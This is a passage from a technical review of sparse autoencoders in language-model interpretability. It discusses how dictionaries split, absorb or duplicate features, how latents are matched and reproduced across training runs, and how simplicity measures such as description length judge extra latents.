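In one-to-one assignment, no two latents may share a partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest average similarity. Paulo and Belrose ran it separately on the encoder and decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both runs, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

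For the split French latent, nearest-neighbour matching pairs all four pieces with the original, but pairs the original with only one of them. One-to-one assignment matches one piece to the original and leaves the other three with unrelated partners or none. Those three then look like latents that only one SAE found, although each has a decoder cosine of 1 with the original. Leask and colleagues avoided this by linking every pair above the cutoff and treating each connected group as a unit, so the original and its four pieces form one group.

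Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport, which allows partial matches. Each latent has a mass equal to its share of its dictionary's total energy, $a_j$ in one dictionary and $b_k$ in the other. A plan $P$ states how much mass goes from each latent $j$ to each latent $k$, with $\sum_k P_{jk} = a_j$ and $\sum_j P_{jk} = b_k$. The chosen plan minimises

$$\sum_{j,k} P_{jk}\,c_{jk} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,a\otimes b), \qquad c_{jk} = 2\,(1-\rho_{\text{act}}(j,k)).$$

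The cost $c_{jk}$ is 0 for latents that always fire in proportion to each other and 2 for latents that never fire together. The KL term, with strength $\varepsilon$, penalises plans that differ from the one that spreads every latent's mass in proportion to $b$. It makes the solution unique and easier to compute, but it also blurs the matches.

Considered on its own, the split latent sends exactly a quarter of its mass to each piece. These fractions describe the split correctly, but each match has a cost of 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, half the maximum, even though the split loses no information. In a full dictionary, other latents also compete for the same mass.

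The fractions can also describe absorption, where a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's role. If 36 percent of the general latent's energy goes to the specific one, the original general latent has a co-activation of 0.8 with what remains of it and 0.6 with the specific latent. In the idealised model of Suvorikova and colleagues, as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the plan sends 64 percent of the original latent's mass to what remains of it and 36 percent to the specific latent. This result depends on measuring cost by co-activation, since they also construct a case where a different plan is best under causal costs.

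### What the matches look like in four language models

Suvorikova and colleagues applied this method to SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For TinyStories-1M, a very small model trained on children's stories, they used dictionaries of 64 latents. For TinyStories-33M, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, they used dictionaries of 3,072 and 6,144 latents. The main comparisons used five SAEs for each combination of model and dictionary size.

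On TinyStories-1M they also calculated several older scores for the same SAEs. These are the averages over all pairs of SAEs on stories about family:

| Measure | Average, one-to-one | Average, nearest neighbour | Latents with a match of 0.7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | 0.41 | 0.44 | 1% |
| Co-activation | 0.57 | 0.62 | 29% |

The dictionaries have almost nothing in common when compared by direction, but more than a quarter of the latents have a counterpart with a similar firing pattern. Part of this gap is an artefact of measuring co-activation, because 16 of the 64 latents fire at each position and unrelated latents therefore often fire together by chance. Ordinary correlation, which first subtracts each latent's mean activation, gave a one-to-one average of 0.48 instead of 0.57.

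The text also affects the match. In TinyStories-1M, the average transport cost was 1.054 on stories about family and 1.028 on stories about animals. The gap was small, but it had the same sign in all 190 pairs when the researchers trained 20 SAEs. Decoder cosine cannot detect this difference because the decoder directions don't depend on the text. In the three larger models, with ten SAEs each at the smaller width, the researchers could not distinguish the average difference from zero. Individual matches still depended on the subject. Of the 120 transported fractions tested in each setting of the larger models, 55 to 73 differed significantly between the two subjects.

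A match between two latents can be uneven. In one pair from TinyStories-1M, two latents from different SAEs both fired mostly on "mom", "dad" and "my". On family stories, 99 percent of the smaller latent's mass went to the larger one, but this was only 55 percent of the mass the larger one received. The larger latent therefore matches nearly all of the smaller one, but it also matches other latents.

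Much of the disagreement came from latents with little energy. In the larger models, latents that together held about 10 percent of the energy accounted for 28 to 40 percent of the total transport cost, while those that held half the energy accounted for 16 to 29 percent. Comparing only the strongest latents would therefore make two dictionaries look more alike than they are.

The fractions are less trustworthy for some models than for others. When the researchers compared a dictionary with itself, each latent should have sent all its mass to itself. At the $\varepsilon$ used for the larger models, 73 to 81 percent of the mass did so in GPT-2 and TinyStories-33M, but only 28 to 29 percent did in Pythia, so most of what the plan reports for Pythia could be blur. Rare text can also make the estimates unreliable when there are few documents. In a simulation where 0.5 percent of documents strongly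 affected the result, intervals meant to contain the true values 95 percent of the time did so only 27.5 percent of the time with 64 documents, but 93.5 percent with 4,096.

All these experiments measured cost by co-activation. They do not test whether the matched latents have the same effect on the network's output.

### Average maximum cosine

Many comparisons reduce two dictionaries to a single number, the average over one dictionary of each latent's best decoder cosine in the other:

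$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_k\; d_j\cdot d_k.$$

This score is quick to compute but a poor test for redundancy. Paulo and Belrose object that many latents can share one nearest neighbour. If one dictionary contains ten copies of a latent and the other contains one, all ten copies score 1. The French latent and its four pieces also score 1 in both directions. Adding latents to the second dictionary can never lower the score.

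Paulo and Belrose found that most latents had the same best cosine similarity under nearest-neighbour matching as under one-to-one assignment. But they compared dictionaries of equal width, so one-to-one assignment can give every latent a partner.

An average score also doesn't show how the matches are distributed. A score of 0.6 could come from a dictionary where half the latents match perfectly and half score 0.2, or one where every latent scores 0.6. Paulo and Belrose found that latents fell into two clusters, those with a close counterpart and those without one. The average also gives dead latents the same weight as latents that fire constantly.

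Even random directions score above zero, because each latent's score is the highest of many comparisons. With 64 random directions in 64 dimensions, the expected score is about 0.3, which makes the 0.44 on TinyStories-1M less impressive. With 3,072 random directions in 768 dimensions, it is about 0.13.

### Comparing written descriptions

A language model can describe what activates each latent, and similar descriptions suggest similar latents. Paulo and Belrose generated descriptions for two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M. They tested each description on 200 passages, half of which activated the latent, and scored it by how well it could be used to identify that half. The average score was 0.72 out of 1. For two latents with a cosine similarity of 0.97, both descriptions referred to adverbs of frequency such as "often". Paulo and Belrose chose their published examples partly for high scores,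 so these do not show how often descriptions agree.

Descriptions are the weakest of the four measures because they are too coarse to distinguish duplicates from related latents. In one of the SAEs, one latent was described as abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations, and another as abbreviated geographical or institutional references, usually in legal citations. Both descriptions scored at least 0.85. They would fit two near-copies, a specific latent and a more general one, or pieces of one concept that never fire together. Descriptions of what activates a latent also omit its effect on the output.

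## Why sparse autoencoders spread one feature over several latents

Similarity scores can show that a dictionary contains near-copies or pieces of one feature, but not what caused them. The cause is often the training objective, because reconstructing a feature with several latents can give a loss no higher than using one, and sometimes lower.

### What the sparsity penalty permits

The activity penalty, usually called the L1 penalty, is the same whether one latent represents a feature or two copies split it, as latents B and C did in the French network. If a feature adds $z\,d$ to the activation, where $d$ has length one, every way of dividing $z$ between latents along $d$ gives a total penalty of $z$.

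L0, the number of active latents, does change. If an SAE keeps only the $k$ largest activations, two copies that fire together occupy two of the $k$ places, and merging them would free one for something else. Copies can avoid this cost by taking turns, which is possible if their encoders respond to different inputs. The table shows the totals for a feature that is present at strength 2 on 100 tokens:

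| Arrangement | Total L1 cost | Total count of active latents |
|---|---|---|
| One latent | 200 | 100 |
| Two copies, each at half strength | 200 | 200 |
| Two copies, each firing on 50 tokens | 200 | 100 |

A copy takes up a place in the dictionary where another latent might reduce the reconstruction error. But training may not find that more useful latent, and in a very wide dictionary there may be little error left to remove. The L1 penalty discourages inexact copies from firing together. If two latents point 10 degrees to either side of $d$, they need a total strength of $z/\cos 10^\circ$, about 1.5 percent more than a single latent along $d$. The extra penalty shrinks to zero as the copies become exact.

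An L1 penalty therefore does not remove exact copies. A separate penalty on correlation can remove some of them. In *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, Oursland (2026) trains a sparse encoder with no decoder or L1 penalty and reports that a decorrelation term prevented redundant units. This term sums the squared correlations between all pairs of different units, counting each pair in both orders, so two perfectly correlated units add 2.

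In an ordinary SAE, the same term would detect copies that fire together but mostly miss copies that fire on different inputs. If two copies fire at constant strength, each on a separate 0.5 percent of inputs, their correlation is about −0.005, and they add only 0.00005 to the term.

### Splitting and absorption

Absorption can reduce the training loss, so training favours it. The standard example comes from Chanin and colleagues, who described absorption in 2024. The general feature, or parent, is that a word starts with S, and the more specific feature, or child, is that the word is "short". The child is present only when the parent is present too.

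Let the two features have directions at right angles, with strengths $z_1$ for the parent and $z_2$ for the child. If each has its own latent, both latents fire on "short", at a cost of $z_1 + z_2$. Now let the child's latent tilt towards the parent's direction, so that it supplies a fraction $\alpha$ of the parent's contribution whenever it fires. The parent's latent needs only the remaining $(1-\alpha)z_1$, and the total cost on "short" becomes

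$$(1-\alpha)\,z_1 + \sqrt{\alpha^2 z_1^2 + z_2^2}.$$

The square root is the length of the child latent's new contribution, which combines two parts at right angles. With both strengths equal to 1, the penalty is 2 when $\alpha = 0$, 1.62 when $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1.41 when $\alpha = 1$. It keeps falling until absorption is complete, when the parent's latent no longer activates on "short". A researcher who labels that latent "starts with S" will then find that "short" is an unexplained exception.

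Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *C2R* that the L1 penalty favours absorption in this way. A limit of $k$ active latents also favours it, because full absorption reduces the number of latents active on "short" from two to one. Partial absorption does not reduce the number, because both latents still fire.

The proof compares arrangements that reconstruct the activation equally well. They can do so when the ratio between the parent's and child's strengths is constant. If the ratio varies from input to input, a single fixed direction cannot reproduce both contributions, so reducing activity this way increases the reconstruction error.

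Feature splitting also reduces the number of active latents, but it needs a wider dictionary. Where a narrow dictionary might have a single latent for mathematics, a wider one can have separate latents for algebra, geometry and topology, each pointing partly along the shared mathematics direction. A text on geometry then needs only the geometry latent rather than a general and a specific one, and the general latent disappears. In the dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into latents for its letters, its digits and encoded ordinary text.

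A sparse autoencoder can also spread a feature over several latents when the features are independent rather than hierarchical. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes independently. Six latents are enough, one for each colour and shape, but a blue square then activates two of them. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one is active per input, and if the colour and shape each have strength 1, the L1 penalty falls from 2 to 1.41. Ten colours and ten shapes would need 20 separate latents but 100 combined ones, so the width a researcher chooses limits how far the autoencoder can combine independent features.

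### What an optimal dictionary can contain

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet under the L1 objective. The analysis covers an ideal case in which latents can take any nonnegative activations, unrestricted by an encoder. A dictionary is not optimal if a small change in the activations and directions would lower the loss.

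The general condition compares each latent with all the others at once. For two latents $j$ and $k$, each inactive on some inputs, it implies

$$\min_{h_j(x)=0}\frac{h_k(x)}{\mathbb E[h_k]} \;\le\; 1 - d_j\cdot d_k \;\le\; \max_{h_j(x)=0}\frac{h_k(x)}{\mathbb E[h_k]}.$$

Both ends of the range come from the lowest and highest activations of latent $k$ on inputs where latent $j$ is inactive, measured relative to latent $k$'s average over all inputs. The quantity in the middle is 0 for identical directions, 1 for perpendicular directions and 2 for opposite ones.

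Let $j$ be a latent for dogs and $k$ one for labradors. Whenever the dog latent is inactive, the labrador latent is inactive too, so both ends of the range are 0. The condition then holds only if the two latents have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain separate latents for a parent feature and its child. If the labrador latent absorbs the labrador cases, the dog latent means "dogs other than labradors". When either latent is inactive, the other is sometimes inactive and sometimes far above its average, so the condition is easy to meet. Dorrell describes absorption as splitting in which one of the pieces means "none of the others".

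Exact copies also satisfy Dorrell's condition. The middle quantity is 0 for them, so both only need to be inactive on some input. This is true whether they split each activation between them or activate on different inputs. The condition therefore rules out hierarchies but not duplicates, which agrees with the arithmetic above.

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for one layer of GPT-2 small. Among 3,700 latents that fired often enough to test, no pair violated it on the kind of web text used for training. No pair violated it on English Wikipedia either, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. Many of these pairs were hierarchical. For example, a latent for French loanwords fired so widely on French Wikipedia that it was active whenever a latent for "as" or "like" was. Latents that are mutually exclusive on an SAE's training text can therefore fire together on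 other text.

An optimal dictionary cannot simply leave out the child feature either. If it has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, the dog latent tilts towards the labrador direction at the optimum. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so they do not predict whether a given SAE will split a parent feature or absorb part of it.

Dorrell also proves that, for a single quantity that varies along one line, the optimal dictionary uses one latent if the penalty is weak and the quantity is at its lowest value on more than half of all inputs. Otherwise, it uses two latents with opposite directions. This result supports the explanation given earlier for the opposite pairs of dense latents that Sun and colleagues found.

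In principle, splitting can continue until every input has its own latent. Whenever an input activates two latents with different directions, a single latent along their sum can reconstruct the same activation with a lower L1 penalty. Dorrell's guarantee that splitting reaches this limit requires up to $N(N+1)/2$ latents for $N$ inputs, or about 500,000 for 1,000 inputs. Real dictionaries have far fewer latents relative to their training data, so the result describes a tendency but does not establish how much splitting occurs in practice.

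### Moving latents from one dictionary to another

Leask and colleagues use a method called stitching to measure how much of a wider dictionary is new. When they compared two GPT-2 small dictionaries, 657 of the wider one's 1,536 latents fell below the cosine similarity cutoff of 0.7 and counted as new. The other 879 largely covered what the narrower dictionary already represented.

The researchers then turned the narrower SAE into the wider one in two stages. First they added the new latents, which reduced the reconstruction error but increased the number of latents active at once. Then they replaced groups of old latents with their counterparts from the wider SAE, which on average reduced the error further and also reduced the number of active latents. They repeated the procedure, doubling the width each time, up to 12,288 latents. The extra width thus served partly to capture information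 the narrower SAE lacked and partly to represent more sparsely what it already captured.

Some latents in the wider dictionaries closely resembled several latents in a narrower one, as one would expect if they stood for combinations such as "blue square". Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary instead of on the network's activations. The second SAE had 2,304 latents, which they call meta-latents, and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. One latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

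GPT-4o-mini, a language model, was given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked to pick that latent's description from five options. It was right for 73 percent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse.

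These results show that many latents are partly combinations of simpler directions. The meta-latents explained only 55 percent of the variation in the decoder directions, so the Einstein latent may contain something that its parts lack. The second SAE also has a sparsity limit, so the meta-latents could themselves be combinations. The experiment did not test whether GPT-2 uses the meta-latents.

### Which latents recur when training is repeated

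A latent that depends on the SAE's random starting weights is a weak candidate for a feature of the network itself. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only those weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder both matched those of a latent in the other SAE. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42 percent of their latents. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the share was 30 percent.

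Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of the latents in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight, so additional runs were still finding new latents. Longer training increased the overlap, while wider dictionaries and a larger number of active latents reduced it. Latents that recurred in more SAEs tended to have more accurate written descriptions. Many that appeared in only one also had accurate descriptions, so an accurate description does not show that another run would find the same latent.

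Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent whose decoder vector matched it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent recurred in about 75 percent of the other SAEs. About 52 percent of latents were stable (recurring in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs), and about 10 percent were unstable (recurring in at most 5 percent). These shares are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who also required the encoders to match and studied wider SAEs on other networks.

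The type of SAE mattered a great deal. The table compares four types at a similar number of active latents:

| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| Several limits on active latents at once | 64 | 88% | 72% | 2.8% |
| Learned firing threshold for each latent | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| Fixed limit on active latents | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

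The L1 penalty does not discourage exact copies, but it gave the most repeatable dictionaries, though with worse reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between runs with L1. This stability is not evidence against duplication, because if every run contains three copies of a latent, all three count as stable. In their main setting, Gerasimov and colleagues found almost the same matches when they allowed each latent only one partner, which suggests that few latents there were extra copies present in one run but missing from another.

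Unstable latents mattered little for the network's predictions. They fired on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less. Many unstable latents responded to word fragments or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11 percent for stable latents.

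With more training, the unstable share fell only to about 8 percent, levelling off near 10 billion tokens. The amount of data matters more at smaller scales. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The share of latents with a strict match in the reference rose from 2 percent after 5 million tokens to 29 percent after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference's at 5 million. Absorption did not fall consistently with more data, which is what we would expect if the objective causes it, rather than too little training.

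### Replaceable latents in a shared subspace

An unstable latent may also belong to one of many sets of latents that describe the same region of activation space equally well. For example, three latents that point 120 degrees apart in a plane can rebuild any activation in that plane with nonnegative coefficients. Another run might find three latents halfway between these. Each latent's best cosine in the other dictionary is then 0.5, below the cutoff, so all six count as unstable. Either set can replace the other, but a dictionary that loses all three of its latents can no longer represent the plane.

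Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The directions of unstable latents from one run occupied a subspace that also captured those from other runs well. Its effective dimension was 59 to 65 percent of the available dimensions, compared with about 80 percent for stable latents, but this is still far more than the two dimensions of a plane. Their artificial test was closer to the example above, with 80 features in 32 dimensions and 20 more confined to one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but a latent for one of the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time.

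Each unstable latent may therefore be replaceable while the group is not. The claim about the group is an inference from geometry, since removing many unstable latents at once had only a modest effect on GPT-2's predictions. A group could still be important on the few inputs that activate it, and an average over all text would hide this.

Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from stable latents pooled across training runs. After brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary ones. However, some latents drifted towards less repeatable directions during that training, which suggests that such directions help reconstruction.

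### Changing the training objective

Several SAE designs are meant to prevent splitting and absorption during training. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested parts of the dictionary, each of which has to reconstruct the activation on its own. The smallest part has too few latents to cover every specific case separately, so it needs general ones. OrtSAE penalises latents whose decoder directions are similar. This penalty discourages exact copies whether or not they fire together, but it affects absorption only indirectly, through the tilt of the child latent's decoder direction toward the parent's.

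C²R, the method of Jin and colleagues, looks at activations across a whole batch of inputs. Let $H_j$ be the list of latent $j$'s activations on the batch, and let $n(j)$ be the latent whose decoder direction is closest to $d_j$. The method adds a multiple of

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max(0,\; d_j\cdot d_{n(j)})^2\,\big(\|H_j\| + \|H_{n(j)}\|\big)$$

to the loss. The length $\|H_j\|$ is the square root of the summed squared activations, which makes taking turns expensive. In the example of 100 tokens at strength 2, a single latent has a length of 20, while two copies that fire on 50 tokens each have a total length of 28.3. Two copies at half strength on all 100 tokens have a total of 20, the same as one latent, so the lengths do not detect them. The cosine factor does, because it is highest for identical directions and pushes them apart.

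The theoretical guarantee against absorption that Jin and colleagues describe is conditional. In their analysis of two latents, let $A$ be the parent's summed squared activation on inputs without the child, and $B$ the corresponding sum for the child's own contribution. The sum of lengths is lowest when the level of absorption is $\alpha = 1/(1+\sqrt{A/B})$, not when $\alpha = 0$. They report a median $A/B$ of about 82 in trained SAEs, which gives a minimum at roughly 10 percent absorption. Absorption was above each pair's minimum in 88 percent of the 4,555 absorbed pairs they examined, so the penalty would reduce absorption in those pairs but not eliminate it.

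The comparison of the three designs used Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 65,536 latents. Duplication was measured by finding each latent's highest cosine similarity between its decoder vector and any other in the same dictionary, then averaging over all latents.

| Design | Absorption and splitting | Similarity of nearest directions | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Lowest | Much higher than C²R | Worse than a standard SAE |
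| OrtSAE | Higher than C²R | Slightly higher than C²R | Preserved |
| C²R | Lowest among designs that preserved reconstruction | Lowest | Preserved |

The developers of C²R made this comparison after tuning its strength to the highest value that left reconstruction intact. Matryoshka SAEs may still be better for someone who wants general latents and can accept a larger reconstruction error. They did about as well as C²R on two tests that remove selected latents to change what a simple classifier can read from the activations. Merging latents too readily is also a risk. When Jin and colleagues applied their penalty without regard to direction, absorption fell sharply but reconstruction became much worse. They acknowledge that even the selective version may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar.

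### Splits that mark a real distinction

A wider dictionary sometimes separates things that a narrower one had wrongly combined. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) studied two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, one latent fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers toy and film franchise. A dictionary of 131,072 latents had separate latents for these subjects. Merging those latents would make the dictionary smaller but give the reader one label for unrelated subjects.

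Peng and colleagues also question whether latents keep splitting as dictionaries grow. About 70 percent of the directions in their 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every wider dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. They propose that networks have a fixed set of basic features, and that wider SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. If so, a general latent that splits at a medium width should return at a larger one.

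In one case of absorption, a sparse autoencoder with 512 latents had a latent for the initial letter "a" that fired on 96 percent of test examples beginning with "ab". In an autoencoder with 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent fired on only 24 percent of them, and a new latent for "ab" covered most of the rest. The new latent's direction contained some of the general "a" direction, as expected under absorption. Still wider autoencoders again had a latent that identified the letter "a" well.

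The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest ones. This suggests that the limit on active latents caused the splitting, not the dictionary size. It also reduces the apparent conflict with Dorrell, whose L1 objective penalizes all activity. With a fixed limit, activating both a parent and a child carries no penalty until the limit is reached. The theory of Peng and colleagues also assumes that the strengths of parent and child vary enough that one direction cannot represent both. Their experiments covered only embedding models, so the return of general latents still needs testing on the internal layers of models that generate text.

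Some features also need several latents because they do not lie along a single line. Leask and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues, who found a group of GPT-2 latents that arrange the days of the week in a circle. If the days are evenly spaced around this circle, seven latents can represent them with one active at a time. Three latents 120 degrees apart could also represent every day, usually with two active. Neither set is uniquely correct, and Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2026 argument by Bhalla and colleagues that multidimensional concepts generally allow several valid sets of latents. A single latent can't replace either set, because it varies only in strength along one direction and would lose the circular order.

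The four French latents from the earlier example are different because they share one direction. Later layers receive only the activation, and a contribution along that direction is the same whether it comes from the news latent or the recipe latent. The distinction between news and recipes may be real, but the network must represent it elsewhere in the activation. When the latents that split a feature have different directions, they can carry a distinction that later layers could use, and ablation can test whether those layers use it.

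## Whether an extra feature earns its place by simplicity

Even when later layers use the distinction between two latents, a researcher still has to decide whether an explanation should list both. Researchers usually apply Occam's razor, which favors the simpler of two explanations that account for the data equally well. This requires a measure of simplicity, and which explanation is simpler can depend on the measure chosen.

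### Three measures of simplicity

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses the philosophy of science to compare ways of explaining networks, and distinguishes three measures of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of entities in the explanation. Conciseness is its description length, the number of bits needed to state the explanation to someone with the same background knowledge. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation.

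The circle of weekdays in GPT-2 shows how these measures can disagree. Either seven latents or three can represent the days. A decoder direction in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers, so writing one down at 8 bits per number takes 6,144 bits. A program can generate either set of directions from two directions that span the circle's plane and a short rule for placing the others.

| Measure | Seven latents | Three latents |
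|---|---|---|
| Latents in the dictionary | 7 | 3 |
| Latents active for one day | 1 | usually 2 |
| Bits to list the directions | 43,008 | 18,432 |
| Bits for a short program | 12,288 plus a rule | 12,288 plus a rule |

Parsimony, the preference for fewer entities, gives two answers about an extra feature, depending on whether one counts all the latents in the dictionary or only those active at one time. Sparse autoencoders use the second count. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that counting also treats simple and complicated entities as equal. Measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest program avoids both problems, but no general method can find that program. Description length is a compromise because anyone can calculate it after choosing a code, though the result depends partly on the code.

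### A sparse autoencoder as a code

In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) treat an SAE as a way of sending a network's activations to another person. The sender transmits the decoder once, then the latents' activations for each input, and the receiver rebuilds the network's activations to within an agreed error. The decoder's share of the total message length shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows, so they ignore it. An MDL-SAE (MDL stands for minimum description length) is the SAE with the shortest description among those that meet the agreed error.

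If the receiver knows nothing about how often each latent fires, the description length per input is at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D),$$

where $D$ is the width of the dictionary and $B$ is the number of bits for one activation. Each active latent needs $\log_2 D$ bits to identify it and $B$ bits to state its strength. For a published SAE on GPT-2 small with $L_0 = 65$, $D = 25{,}000$ and $B = 7$, this gives about 1,405 bits per token.

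Doubling the width adds one bit for each active latent, or 65 bits if $L_0$ stays at 65. The wider dictionary therefore gives a shorter description only if it reduces $L_0$ to 62 or lower. Under a plain sparsity measure, any reduction in $L_0$ would count as an improvement.

Neither extreme gives a short description. Sending all 768 numbers of the activation takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary with one latent for every possible passage of 128 tokens has an $L_0$ of 1, but identifying that latent takes about 1,999 bits, or 2,006 with its strength. The published total is 13,993 bits because that calculation multiplies by $B$ instead of adding it, as the bound does. The comparison somewhat favors the SAE, which explains only 93 percent of the variance, while the two extremes lose nothing.

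To find an MDL-SAE, researchers have to train many SAEs of different widths and sparsities, because description length is not part of the training loss. They keep those with an acceptable error, round the activations as coarsely as that error allows, and compare the description lengths.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They trained the SAEs on the images themselves, aimed for the same test error of 0.015 each time, and rounded each nonzero activation to about 5 bits. Narrow dictionaries with many active latents learned small fragments of digits, and their descriptions were long because they included so many activations. Very wide dictionaries with few active latents learned near-copies of whole digits, and their descriptions were also long because specifying which latents were active took more bits. The shortest description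 came from a dictionary in between, whose latents resembled pen strokes that several digits share.

Most people would probably also describe a digit by its strokes, so the experiment supports description length as a guide to reusable parts. But the researchers judged the latents by eye, and they had no network whose features they could compare with the strokes. They also noticed that dead latents seemed to become more common at about the width where the description length began to rise, though they did not test this systematically.

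### When a combined latent shortens the description

The bound above assumes no knowledge of how often each latent fires. With that knowledge, a sender can use short codes for common events. For a latent that is either on or off and fires with probability $p$, the average cost per input is the entropy

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Ayonrinde and colleagues use simplicity to decide when a dictionary should have a separate latent for a combination of two features. Suppose features A and B each occur on 10 percent of inputs. A dictionary with one latent for each can represent their combination by activating both. A split dictionary has three latents that never fire together: one for A alone, one for B alone and one for "A and B", which points along the sum of the other two directions. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly.

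Without the combined latent, the description takes $2H(0.1)$, or 0.938 bits. If A and B are independent, they occur together on 1 percent of inputs, and the split dictionary needs $2H(0.09) + H(0.01)$, or 0.954 bits, so the combined latent is dispensable. If they occur together on 8 percent of inputs, the split dictionary needs only $2H(0.02) + H(0.08)$, or 0.685 bits, so the combined latent is worth having. The two dictionaries need the same number of bits when A and B occur together on about 2.5 percent of inputs.

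| | A and B independent | A and B together on 8% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Average active latents, two-latent dictionary | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average active latents, split dictionary | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Bits with a separate code for each latent, two-latent dictionary | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Bits with a separate code for each latent, split dictionary | 0.954 | 0.685 |
| Bits with a joint code, either dictionary | 0.938 | 0.680 |

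Sparsity favours the split in both cases, while description length favours it only when the combination is common enough. But the description-length result depends on giving each latent its own code. A joint code assigns a codeword to each possible state of the whole dictionary. Both dictionaries have the same four states (neither feature, A alone, B alone, or both), and each state is as common in one dictionary as in the other. With a joint code, the two dictionaries therefore have the same description length.

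Ayonrinde and colleagues justify separate codes by requiring what they call independent additivity: a person should be able to understand each latent on its own and explain several together by adding up their explanations. This is reasonable because a dictionary of 25,000 latents has about 312 million pairs, far too many to study one by one. However, a requirement about what people can understand doesn't show how the network works. A network could have a dedicated detector for a rare combination of A and B that writes along the sum of their directions, and the shortest separate code would still leave that detector out.

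### Copies, dead latents and absorption

Separate codes also penalise exact copies, including copies that fire on different inputs, which the L1 penalty and L0 both miss. If two copies fire together, the message has to encode both. If a latent that fires on 1 percent of inputs is replaced by two copies that each fire on half of those inputs, the code length per input rises from $H(0.01)$, or 0.081 bits, to $2H(0.005)$, or 0.091 bits. The increase is one extra bit each time a copy fires, to identify which copy it was.

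A dead latent adds almost nothing to the description length under the same code. A latent that never fires has zero entropy, so it adds only the 6,144 bits for its decoder direction, which the sender transmits once. Over a million tokens, that is 0.006 bits per token. Under the cruder bound, if half of the 25,000 latents are dead, removing them saves one bit per active latent, or 65 bits per token. A researcher who wants to count dead latents against a dictionary therefore has to include the decoder in the description length or count them separately.

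Minimizing description length can also favor absorption, as the sparsity penalties do. Suppose that animals appear on 10 percent of inputs and that half of those animals are birds. Encoding a general animal latent and a bird latent separately takes $H(0.1) + H(0.05)$, or 0.755 bits. If the bird latent absorbs the birds, so that the general latent fires only on other animals, the total falls to $2H(0.05)$, or 0.573 bits.

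Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a tree-shaped dictionary as a remedy. The sender specifies the bird latent's state only when the animal latent is active, which takes $H(0.1) + 0.1\,H(0.5)$, or 0.569 bits. This keeps the general latent intact, and the description is never longer than the absorbed version, though here it is only 0.004 bits shorter. But the tree-shaped dictionary activates two latents for every bird, so an SAE trained for sparsity would not learn it.

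Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that MDL-SAEs avoid undesired splitting, give a principled way to choose width and make explanations unique. The calculations above support the weaker claim that description length gives a definite answer once someone has chosen a code, but a different code can reverse that answer on dead latents and absorption.

### Explanations that are hard to vary

An explanation can be short for its accuracy and still contain a part that does nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi address this with a criterion from the physicist David Deutsch, who argued that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that one cannot easily adjust it to fit whatever data turn up. They define a score for an explanation $E$,

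$$\mathrm{hv}(E) = \log P(x \mid E) - k(E),$$

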